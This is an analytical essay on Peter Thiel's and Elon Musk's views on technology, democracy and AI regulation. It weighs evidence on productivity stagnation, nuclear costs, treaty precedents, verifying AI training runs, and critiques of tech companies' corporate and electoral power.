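The theorem can't support that conclusion. It compares a process with its own reverse, so it doesn't rank two different futures. It also doesn't show that a change should happen sooner. Releasing a lot of energy doesn't require intelligence, since the Sun releases more in a second than people have used in all of history. And even if physics made one future more likely, people would still have to ask whether it was good. A reader commenting under the notes illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the patient's body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

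Verdon's better argument, which doesn't depend on the physics, is that regulators have to work with simple models of a very complicated economy, and a mistake at the top affects everyone below. In markets, people try many things at once and drop those that fail. He cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more among its members. By analogy, a society that permits more experiments should improve faster.

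This works as long as each failure stays small. When a bad restaurant closes, people can eat elsewhere, but a failure that kills the whole population leaves no survivors to select among. Verdon tries to reassure people by saying that more intelligent systems will have an evolutionary advantage and that conscious ones will outcompete unconscious ones. Even if both claims were true, they would reassure only someone who didn't care which species survived. He says openly that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence doesn't have to stay in living bodies.

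Verdon and Thiel also disagree about whether tyranny could last. Verdon thinks top-down control will fail even with total surveillance, because a society is too complex to steer. If he is right, the permanent world state that Thiel fears would collapse. Thiel thinks AI could make central planning work, which would refute one of e/acc's main arguments against government control.

Verdon cites both Srinivasan and Land in his footnotes. His movement, e/acc, has mostly indirect links to Thiel and Musk. Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, interviewed Verdon and called e/acc "the antidote" to gloomy science fiction. Verdon has said that Musk and Jeff Bezos earned the right to shape humanity's future in space (Mollman, 2023, *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*). This shows that Verdon admires Musk, but it isn't evidence that Musk returns the admiration.

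In November 2023 OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman, and Verdon, on his social media account, blamed effective altruists. Fortune (2023) quoted the account's advice to company founders: "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly." A board's power to stop a company involves no government, so e/acc's objection to outside control evidently goes further than libertarianism's.

### Andreessen's manifesto

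The best-known accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Marc Andreessen (2023), who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology is left because populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited. He considers markets the best way to discover what a technology is good for, and cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. He expects cheap intelligence and cheap energy to make each other cheaper, until most goods cost very little.

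Andreessen then argues that because AI will save lives, delaying it will lead to deaths, which he calls "a form of murder." The claim that delay leads to deaths is reasonable. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But the same arithmetic applies to risk. With more than 8 billion people alive, a delay that lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.4 percentage points would save about 33 million lives on average. To justify a one-year delay on these terms, someone who accepted Musk's lower estimate of a 10% risk would only have to believe that the delay could reduce it to 9.6%. Andreessen gives no estimate of the risk, and lists "existential risk" among the names of what he sees as a campaign against technology.

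The manifesto is also less hostile to democracy than its sources might suggest. Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and lists both Land and Verdon's account as patron saints. Land expected technology to absorb humanity, but Andreessen writes that the machine "works for us." He wants strong liberal democracies and fears that weak ones will lose to autocracies.

Andreessen shares some of his enemies with Thiel, including stagnation and the "universal and homogeneous state" of the philosopher Alexandre Kojève. But he also lists monopolies as an enemy and says that markets prevent them, while Thiel recommends that new companies aim to become monopolies.

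Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" names neither Thiel nor Musk in its list of patron saints, but both have business ties to Andreessen. Thiel and Andreessen sat on Facebook's board together for more than a decade. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, committed $400 million to Musk's purchase of Twitter and later invested in Musk's AI company, xAI, so it makes money if xAI does well.

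### Five questions

The table compares Thiel and Musk with the two movements that critics most often associate with them. Neoreaction's position on technology is hard to summarize because Yarvin cares mostly about order and Land mostly about acceleration.

| Question | Thiel | Musk | Neoreaction | e/acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is faster progress good by default? | Mostly yes, because he fears stagnation more | Yes for rockets and robots; he has backed slowing AI | Yes for Land; Yarvin puts order first | Yes, as good in itself |
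| What is the state for? | Very little in 2009; later, great projects and resisting a world state | Carrying out voters' choices with few rules | Earning a profit for its owners by governing well | Competing with other organizations, without steering technology |
| Is democracy worth keeping? | He doubts it but names no replacement | Yes, and he says he wants to restore it | No | The founding notes favor many competing systems |
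| May machines succeed humans? | No, though he wants humans to transform themselves | No, though he expects them to take control | Land welcomes a merger; Yarvin's design concerns human rulers | Yes |
| Does AI need limits? | He opposes nearly all that governments propose | Yes, but he now prefers review by rival companies | The design leaves it to whoever owns the state | No, markets should decide |

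Thiel agrees with e/acc about regulation but not about how progress happens. Andreessen endorses the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", in which each advance speeds up the next. Thiel's stagnation thesis is that this stopped happening outside computing half a century ago. Even in his 2020 preface to a book of confident predictions, he ends by insisting that "the actions we take today will determine the overall outcome." An accelerationist who thinks progress is built into the universe can let it happen, but Thiel thinks somebody has to do the work and that it may fail.

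Thiel also doesn't expect technology to bring salvation. In First Things, he and Sam Wolfe placed the Antichrist on an island run by scientists. He wants people to live much longer, but he sees faith in progress as a poor substitute for religion. He also expects less from AI than e/acc does. The movement expects a "technocapital singularity", while he has compared AI to the internet of the 1990s.

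Musk differs from e/acc most over whether machines should replace humans. When Larry Page accused him of favoring his own species, he replied, "I am pro-human," according to an article quoted by SSC Podcast (2024), which contrasts him with e/acc on this point. Musk's forecasts narrow the difference. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that an economy run by humans would one day look like "cavemen throwing sticks into a fire" (Fortune, 2025). Unlike Verdon, who would gladly replace humans, Musk wants them to survive and benefit from the economy, but he expects machines to run it and do nearly everything that now gives humans power.

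### How well the labels fit

"Techno-libertarian" describes the Thiel of 2009 almost perfectly, when he had given up on voters and was funding ways to escape politics. It describes him much less well now that Palantir sells data analysis to police and intelligence agencies and he has spent years helping to elect people who would use the state's power as he prefers. He still calls himself mostly a libertarian, and on taxes, money and regulation he usually is, but he doesn't share the usual libertarian preference for a weaker presidency.

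The libertarian label fits Musk poorly. He shares the dislike of rules, but SpaceX depends on government contracts, and his complaint about bureaucrats is that they obstruct elected leaders. His Mars plan is the closest he comes to seeking an exit from existing governments, and Thiel says Musk has stopped believing in Mars as a political refuge.

There is a stronger case for calling the two men accelerationists, because people can fairly judge a businessman by what he does. On this view, the label describes a person's effect on the pace of AI, regardless of how he feels about it. Thiel opposes almost every limit on AI that a government could set. His reasons come from Paul's letters instead of thermodynamics, but that would matter little to a legislator counting votes. Musk had already registered an AI company when he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and the company has since sued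 three states over their AI laws.

That is a good argument for using the word "accelerationist" in policy debates, but it can mislead people about what either man will do next. An accelerationist would have opposed California's SB 1047, as Andreessen's firm did, and rejected Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Musk supported both the bill and the call. Someone relying on the label would have correctly predicted xAI's spending and its lawsuits. The label misleads less often about Thiel, who is not known to have supported any major AI safety law.

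"Neoreactionary" is the least justified of the labels. Musk has said he wants more control for elected leaders, and Thiel has rejected Yarvin's remedy. The better evidence for applying it to Thiel is that he funded Yarvin's company, provided the movement with a famous sentence, and has never explained what he would put in democracy's place.

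## Does democratic control slow technology or end in tyranny?

Thiel's case against democratic limits on AI depends on two factual claims. He says that elected governments have badly slowed technology since about 1970, and that international limits on a dangerous technology lead to a world authority that nobody can escape. Either claim could be true without the other. Economists have good data on the slowdown, but the evidence on tyranny comes from a handful of treaties.

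### Productivity before and after 1970

American productivity growth fell at about the time Thiel says. Output per hour of work grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but 1.2% a year from 1973 to 1979, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. Hourly output doubles in about 25 years at 2.8% a year, and in about 50 years at 1.4%, the rate for the 1980s.

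Multifactor productivity, also called total factor productivity, is a closer measure of technological progress. It is the growth in output that remains after economists subtract the growth in labor and capital. It reflects new technology, but also better management and the movement of workers into more productive industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *MFP, output, and combined inputs* gives these averages for private business outside farming:

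| Period | Multifactor productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 1.7% |
| 1960–73 | 2.0% |
| 1973–81 | 0.0% |
| 1981–97 | 0.7% |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7% |
| 2005–18 | 0.4% |

Growth has since picked up a little, to 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

The figures fit Thiel's dates, but democracy alone can't explain them, because the United States held elections throughout, and its best years of growth began four decades after women won the vote. Something more specific must have changed. Regulation could plausibly explain the initial slowdown, since Congress passed major laws on clean air, workplace safety and environmental review in 1969 and 1970. It doesn't explain the later swings, because those laws were still in force when growth recovered after 1997 and when it fell again after 2005.

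### Rival explanations of the slowdown

One early explanation for the productivity slowdown was the price of oil. William Gullickson, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, noted that fuel prices rose almost 150% between 1973 and 1977, after falling through the 1960s. But he found that after 1979 productivity in many manufacturing industries grew about as fast as it had from 1949 to 1973, while growth in the wider business sector stayed slow. This is evidence against oil as a lasting cause. It is also some evidence against regulation, because factories bore much of the cost of the new pollution and safety rules.

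Some of the slowdown may be a measurement error. RAND, a research organization, points out that national accounts largely miss the value of free services such as search engines, and that statisticians may overstate inflation when products improve quickly. These errors could help explain the slowdown after 2005. They can't explain much of the slowdown in the 1970s, before search engines and smartphones existed.

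A more serious rival is that new ideas have become more expensive to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. It then divides the growth rate by that number to get research productivity. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That number kept growing at roughly 35% a year, but sustaining this pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of nearly 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, the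 paper estimates that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

Thiel says the law left computing alone, so if research productivity in chips still fell 18-fold, regulation can't be the general reason for the decline. He could answer that chip companies were free to keep progress going by hiring more researchers, while reactor designers were not. The method also counts spending on clinical trials required by regulators as research effort, so regulation could explain part of the measured decline in medicine.

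Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why anyone should expect constant percentage growth. An engineer who adds a billion transistors to a chip has done far more, in absolute terms, than one who added a thousand in 1971, yet this method can rate the later engineer as less productive. This is a reasonable objection to the word "harder". But Thiel's complaint is also about percentage growth, so anyone who takes the stagnation thesis seriously has to take this rival explanation seriously too.

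### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is Thiel's best example of politics stopping a technology. Economists compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if builders finished it in one night and paid no interest. In the United States, this cost fell for the early demonstration reactors. It then rose by 190% across the 48 reactors that builders started between 1967 and 1978 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to the Cato Institute. Since this increase came before the accident, panic after the accident can't explain it.

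Politics probably explains some of it. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a congressional committee ran nuclear policy in their mutual interest until the 1970s, when new civil society groups and ambitious politicians broke up the alliance and forced a new approach to regulation. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more to build where attitudes and policies are more pro-environmental, but coal plants don't. If those places were just expensive to build in, coal plants should have cost more there too. The author calls this suggestive evidence that local opposition matters. That caution seems right, since the sample is small and the study didn't measure opposition directly.

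Here, democratic constraint raised the price of a technology, as Thiel says it does. The public also had a legitimate complaint, because the same commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power.

Other democracies controlled reactor costs better. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all ever built, in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, and found much milder increases outside the United States. South Korea's most recent reactor cost about 40% less than its first, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, even though the country became a democracy in between. Costs also fell in China, from about $5,180 per kilowatt at an early plant to about $1,300 for the newest units, largely because Chinese parts replaced imports. Evidently, only some democratic institutions make reactors very expensive.

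American nuclear builders were also inefficient. Engineers normally expect the tenth copy of a design to cost less than the first. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* reports that over fifty years American plants based on existing designs cost more than plants based on new ones. In the study, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. But regulation and inefficiency overlap as causes. If an inspector orders a change halfway through construction, the wages of workers left waiting count as a soft cost.

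The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that standard designs worked in France, South Korea and China because central authorities owned both the power system and the nuclear industry, and that the American problem is regulation. Even if that is correct, it doesn't favor the small state Thiel wanted in 2009, because governments owned and planned the cheapest nuclear programs.

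Expensive reactors also can't explain a stagnant economy through electricity prices alone. Americans spend roughly 2% of national income on electricity. Halving its price would raise output once, by about 1%, whereas the drop in multifactor productivity growth between 1960–73 and 2005–18 reduces output by a further 1.6% every year. Thiel can reply that very cheap power would have created industries nobody has thought of. That may be true, but the data on reactor costs can't show it.

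### Democracy and growth across countries

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) found in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* that 25 years after becoming democratic, a country had income per person about 20% higher than it would otherwise have had, or roughly 0.7% of extra growth a year. They followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, classified each as democratic or not in every year, and recorded 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. The result is evidence against the view that democracy slows technology in general, because countries that became democratic should then eventually fall behind those that didn't.

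The difficulty is that dictatorships tend to fall during economic crises. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit democracy with the recovery, while a comparison with stable dictatorships could blame it for the recession it inherited. Acemoglu and his coauthors tried three ways around this:

1. They controlled for each country's fixed characteristics and its income in the preceding years.
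2. They compared countries that became democratic with countries whose recent economic history had made them about equally likely to do so.
3. They used regional waves, such as the spread of democracy through Latin America, to isolate changes that started outside the country.

All three gave an effect of roughly 20 to 25%, but the gain comes slowly. Acemoglu told MIT News that after five or six years the new democracies are "not appreciably richer".

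Ruiz Pozuelo, Slipowitz and Vuletin (2016) disputed an earlier version of this work in *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth*. They surveyed 165 experts on individual countries to find out why each transition had happened. When they looked only at transitions with causes unrelated to the economy, the benefit disappeared. The evidence from regional waves of democracy has a weakness too, because a wave may coincide with foreign aid or new trade. Several older studies found no effect, and one literature review judged the effect "negative or null". The evidence for a 20% gain is therefore decent but contested, though it is much stronger than the evidence that democracy does serious economic harm.

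The 2019 paper also found no evidence that democracy affects total factor productivity, a result more useful to Thiel than its headline finding. Its three estimates of the effect after 25 years ranged from about 12% lower productivity to about 7% higher, and none was clearly different from zero. The economic gains from democracy seemed to come from schooling, health, investment and economic reform. So democracy may make a country richer without making it more inventive, and Thiel's complaint is about invention. Because the study compares democracies with dictatorships, it also doesn't show whether the United States would grow faster with fewer rules, which is a more practical question for Americans than whether to have elections.

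### What AI progress in 2026 changes

AI has recently solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next day. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code. The organizations behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, endorsed it the day after the announcement.

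The economic statistics look ordinary by comparison. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the investment is spent on imports. These figures cover only the effects of spending, not any productivity gains from workers using AI. Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". In July he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019.

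Other economists mostly agree. Four Federal Reserve economists conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom vanishes after adjusting for hours worked and for how intensively firms use their equipment. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported much faster growth, but 3.6% is an annualized rate for a single quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts the gain over the full year to that quarter at 2.1%, the same as the average Furman calculated for the years since 2019.

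The two sets of facts are compatible. Nobody sells a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it adds almost nothing to GDP. Most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and Furman guesses that only about 10% have worked out how to gain much from it. The Fed economists expect large and lasting effects eventually.

This doesn't refute the stagnation thesis, which excepts computing, but it makes the thesis less important as a guide to the future, because progress in computing may now spread to the fields that Thiel thinks have stalled. AI may also help show which of the two main explanations for the slowdown is right. If ideas have become harder to find, medicine and energy should speed up even under today's rules, because AI can do a great deal of research at low cost. If the rules are the main obstacle, AI will produce promising drugs and reactor designs that then wait years for permission. There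 isn't enough evidence yet to tell.

### Three treaties and one refusal

In 1946, governments came closest to creating the kind of world authority that Thiel fears. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work and no country could veto punishments. The Soviet Union refused. The great powers wouldn't hand over control even less than a year after Hiroshima, when fear of the bomb was fresh.

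They later settled for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear materials. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is only partly responsible, since American military protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build weapons, but inspections made it easier for them to trust their neighbors.

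The treaty had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Iraq ran a secret program, discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments responded to the Iraqi program with a stronger inspection agreement that lets the agency visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. Monitoring therefore expanded after a scare, as Thiel would predict, but each country still decides whether to accept the stronger agreement.

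Power became unequal under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no world government resulted. The treaty recognizes five nuclear powers, and the same five hold vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, which is supposed to deal with violators. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no army. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, they acted as national governments. Nuclear weapons have concentrated power more than the limits on them have, because an American president can order a nuclear attack without asking Congress.

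The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Governments negotiated for years over adding inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheaters while exposing biodefense work and companies' secrets. The treaty gave nobody power over anyone else, and it did little to stop its largest violator. This supports half of Thiel's dilemma, since a ban without monitoring can fail to restrain the countries that sign it.

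The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that he is wrong about the other half. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and countries have phased out nearly 99% of those it covers. Members limited trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. But enforcement sometimes failed. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then cracked down, and emissions fell again.

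The protocol does transfer one real power from individual countries to the group. Two-thirds of its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals already on the list, and the decision binds countries that voted against it. In practice, members have decided by consensus, and a country can still withdraw. In nearly forty years, this power has not spread beyond the chemicals.

Three treaties are a small sample, and Thiel could reasonably reply that rivalry between Washington and Moscow kept power divided, and that the treaties' careful wording had little to do with it. If so, a future without strong rivals might go very differently. But the United States and China are strong rivals today, so an AI treaty between them would start with the same protection.

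### Would AI need closer monitoring?

The best reply on Thiel's behalf is that AI is harder to monitor than uranium or CFCs. A bomb program needs rare materials and large industrial plants, and CFCs leave traces in the air. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and the same chips can run a dangerous experiment or a payroll system, so enforcers might need to inspect ordinary computers.

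That isn't yet true of training the most powerful models, which can take tens of thousands of connected chips in one data center, as Carollo and colleagues note. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check such training without involving consumer devices. Specialized chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the records. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them.

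This is less intrusive than it sounds because inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked about 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those chips, provided the snapshots were reliable.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They think governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that much of the technology still needs research. They also warn that the system would need safeguards against abuse. If an inspector can query a chip remotely, a hostile government might be able to switch it off. The most likely danger is an inequality like that of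 the nuclear treaty, with the countries that make the chips gaining power over those that buy them.

The designs would also work only for a limited time. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. If that applied fully to training, a run that needs 50,000 chips today would need only about 200 in five years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold, and would eventually have to inspect small companies and universities. Copies of finished models are a problem even sooner, because running a model takes far less equipment than training one, and developers already release capable models for anyone to download.

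Thiel's warning about keystrokes therefore applies mainly to a permanent ban on anyone making or using a dangerous model. Governments could probably enforce a temporary limit on the largest training runs with inspectors at a few hundred data centers, and they might use the years gained to find defenses that don't depend on stopping everyone.

### Findings that would move each side

In 2025 the United States began a rough test of Thiel's explanation for the slowdown, when President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. If the cost of American reactors then falls close to South Korean levels, that explanation will be much more plausible. If approvals speed up but costs stay high, the main problem is how Americans build things. A study showing that countries lose total factor productivity when they become democratic would support his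 broader claim, while a precise estimate near zero would limit his case to particular rules.

Thiel should worry less about tyranny if inspectors from rival countries verified a real training run without seeing the model or its users' conversations. Supporters of global limits should worry more about it if an inspection body gained the power to punish people without their own government's consent, or if leaving the agreement became too damaging for countries to consider.

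## Do these views serve corporate power?

Many critics of Thiel and Musk care more about who benefits from their arguments than whether they are right. These critics charge that both men's views increase corporate power, meaning the ability of companies and their owners to decide matters of public importance without public consent.

The strongest version of the charge starts from governments' current dependence on a few companies for rockets, satellites, data systems and AI. Voters can't remove the owners of those companies, and SpaceX's outside shareholders can't remove Musk. Thiel tells the public that limits on technology lead to tyranny. Musk says that superintelligence is coming regardless and that officials understand too little to judge it. If people believe either man, the owners will keep making the decisions about these technologies. Both men also spend money to elect politicians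 who would let that happen.

Critics who say these views serve corporate power can mean different things. Some mean that Thiel and Musk don't believe what they say and use it as cover for their businesses. Others accept that both are sincere but think their beliefs serve those businesses anyway. A third group objects that private owners end up making decisions that belong to the public, whatever their motives. Insincerity is the hardest of these to prove, because it takes evidence that a man privately thinks otherwise or drops a view whenever it hurts his interests. The third objection only requires evidence of who makes the decisions.

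### The accusation of insincerity

Giorgio Cesarale and Matteo Pasquinelli, two Italian philosophers, argue in an e-flux essay that Thiel's views serve corporate power. They call his talk of the Antichrist "a marketing cover-up for the privatization of signals intelligence", meaning the interception of communications. Their best evidence is from July 2004, when Thiel presented "The Straussian Moment" at a Stanford conference and recommended secret cooperation between intelligence services. About a year earlier, he had co-founded Palantir, which wanted to sell software to those services. Cesarale and Pasquinelli think he was advertising the need for such a company.

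Thiel had a commercial reason to want more spending on intelligence. But he was unlikely to find customers at a conference on René Girard, and someone who sincerely thought intelligence work was urgent might well have founded the company and written the essay. Cesarale and Pasquinelli also think they can tell what Thiel said in his lectures without examining them, which is a poor way to establish what he believes. They don't settle on what his Antichrist stands for, either. Early in their essay it represents his business competitors rather than America's adversaries, and later it represents China.

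Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, describes a similar pattern in Musk. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 Truthdig conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, she said that Musk warns of apocalypse whenever he can't control a leading AI company, and then announces his own. The pattern fits 2014 and 2015, when Google bought DeepMind, Musk began likening AI to a demon, and he then helped found OpenAI. It partly fits 2023. Musk had already registered xAI when he signed the letter calling for a pause, but he announced the company almost four months after the letter, not the next day, as Gebru said.

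The pattern doesn't fit 2017, when Musk asked state governors for regulation while co-chairman of OpenAI. It also doesn't fit his support for SB 1047 in 2024 or for Amodei's slowdown in 2026, because both would have restricted the AI company he controlled by then. Rivalry may explain some of the timing of Musk's warnings, but it is weak evidence that he doesn't believe them.

*Dark shadows under the ivory tower*, an article on Musk's ideology, claims that the purpose of such humanitarian language is "to reinforce an elitist order". Even if Musk's projects do reinforce such an order, that doesn't show that the language is meant to.

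### Sincere beliefs that suit billionaires

Gebru and Torres make a better argument, about beliefs that people in AI sincerely hold. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share members, and many followers look forward to technology that transforms human beings, creates superhuman AI or spreads intelligence through space. The moral reasoning comes from longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

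As Torres explains, longtermists cite an estimate that 10⁵⁸ people could live in the part of the universe humanity can reach. If every possible future person counts as much as a living one, even a one-in-a-trillion improvement in the chance of reaching that future is worth 10⁴⁶ lives, vastly more than ending severe poverty for the roughly 1.3 billion people living in it today. By this reasoning, anyone who might influence the arrival of superhuman AI appears to have the most important job in history.

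Gebru calls these views "a secular religion that aligns very well with large corporations". Billionaires who hold them are expected to spend money on saving humanity, which usually means financing AI, but not to give up their fortunes or treat their workers better. Her example is a racial discrimination case against Tesla, which looks trivial to anyone thinking about the next billion years.

Gebru and Torres's joint paper goes further. The summary on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the drive for human-level AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement and accuses the industry of using the language of safety to "evade accountability". Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the paper's engineering argument. An engineer can test a bridge because its designers specify what it must carry, but nobody can fully test a system with "undefined" uses. A company that sells intelligence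 in general therefore avoids promising anything specific enough for a regulator to check.

The argument fits Musk fairly well. In 2022 he recommended a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill and called it "a close match for my philosophy." The argument fits Thiel less well. He now attacks effective altruists and calls Eliezer Yudkowsky a servant of the Antichrist, though he gave more than $1 million to Yudkowsky's research institute in its early years, and Gebru recalls hearing that he spoke at an effective altruism conference.

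The acronym also groups together people who want opposite policies. Torres says that those who fear superhuman AI and those who want to speed it up mainly disagree about how likely it is to kill everyone. That disagreement matters a great deal to companies, because Yudkowsky's proposed ban would close Musk's largest data centers. Fear of AI has attracted money to new laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as Gebru could point out, but a strict ban would badly hurt the same investors.

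Lichtenberg describes Thiel the way Gebru describes the AI industry. He thinks Thiel's theology may be sincere, but says it gives Thiel's existing political commitments "a cosmic mandate." People find it easier to believe things that justify their work, and they rarely notice this in themselves.

### Public functions in private hands

The historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff treat Musk as an example of a new economic system, which they call Muskism, just as earlier writers called the system of mass production Fordism. In *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026), they reject the idea that Musk wants a weak state. SpaceX benefits when governments are strong enough to buy launches, run satellite networks and fight wars, as long as they need SpaceX to do it. Slobodian and Tarnoff call this arrangement "sovereignty as a service", in which a country keeps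 its legal authority but can exercise some of it only while a company agrees to help.

Their best example is from Ukraine, whose army relies on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. They say Musk turned off the connection to Ukrainian forces early in the war, but the details are disputed. Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, because he feared escalation. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even on Musk's account, one businessman decided whether a country at war could carry out an attack. His fear of escalation may have been reasonable, but presidents and parliaments normally make such decisions.

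In a joint interview for Public Seminar (Zhang 2026), Tarnoff said that technologists' ideology follows their business model. Libertarian ideas made sense when Silicon Valley made its money from consumers and advertising. Companies that sell AI and military software need the state as a customer and partner, so Thiel no longer talks about secession as he did in the 2000s. This is plausible for the industry, but the dates don't fit Thiel well. In 2003 he co-founded Palantir to sell to intelligence agencies, six years before he advised libertarians to escape politics.

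Slobodian also says Musk believes technology can automate consent and so replace representative democracy, according to Boston University's *Quinn Slobodian on Understanding Muskism and the Politics of Tech Power*. Musk's polls on X are probably the closest example. In November 2022 he restored Donald Trump's account after about 52% of some 15 million votes favored it, and declared that the people had spoken. But only X users could vote, and Musk had chosen the question and could have ignored the result. According to Programmable Mutter's *What would Muskism be without Musk?*, the incoherence of Muskism is more instructive than the parts that fit together. This seems the right way to read Musk, since he told reporters in the Oval Office that he wanted to restore ordinary elected government.

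Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, makes the argument about private control without relying on anyone's ideology. In her 2024 book *The Tech Coup*, she describes companies that break into phones for governments, run the cloud systems that public services depend on, and provide communications in war. These companies often have none of the legal mandate, parliamentary oversight or duty to answer information requests that a government agency doing the same work would have. Schaake wants contractors that perform public functions to meet public standards of transparency, and governments to rebuild their own expertise.

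Private launch companies had great power over the American government before Musk did. A joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin carried out nearly all military launches for about a decade, using Russian engines on one of its rockets, until SpaceX won the right to compete in 2015. NASA bought seats from Russia for nine years before SpaceX could carry its astronauts. SpaceX reduced both kinds of dependence by building a cheaper rocket, and did so well that the government now depends on SpaceX.

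### Money in elections

Musk gave $486 million to candidates and political committees in the 2026 midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). That was nearly $200 million more than he gave in 2024. Even before his final donations, he had set a record for a donor who was not on the ballot, according to a New York Times count reported in *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Of the first $276 million, $158 million went to the main group backing Republican Senate candidates and $76 million went to Musk's own turnout group, America PAC, according to *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (Colvin, 2026).

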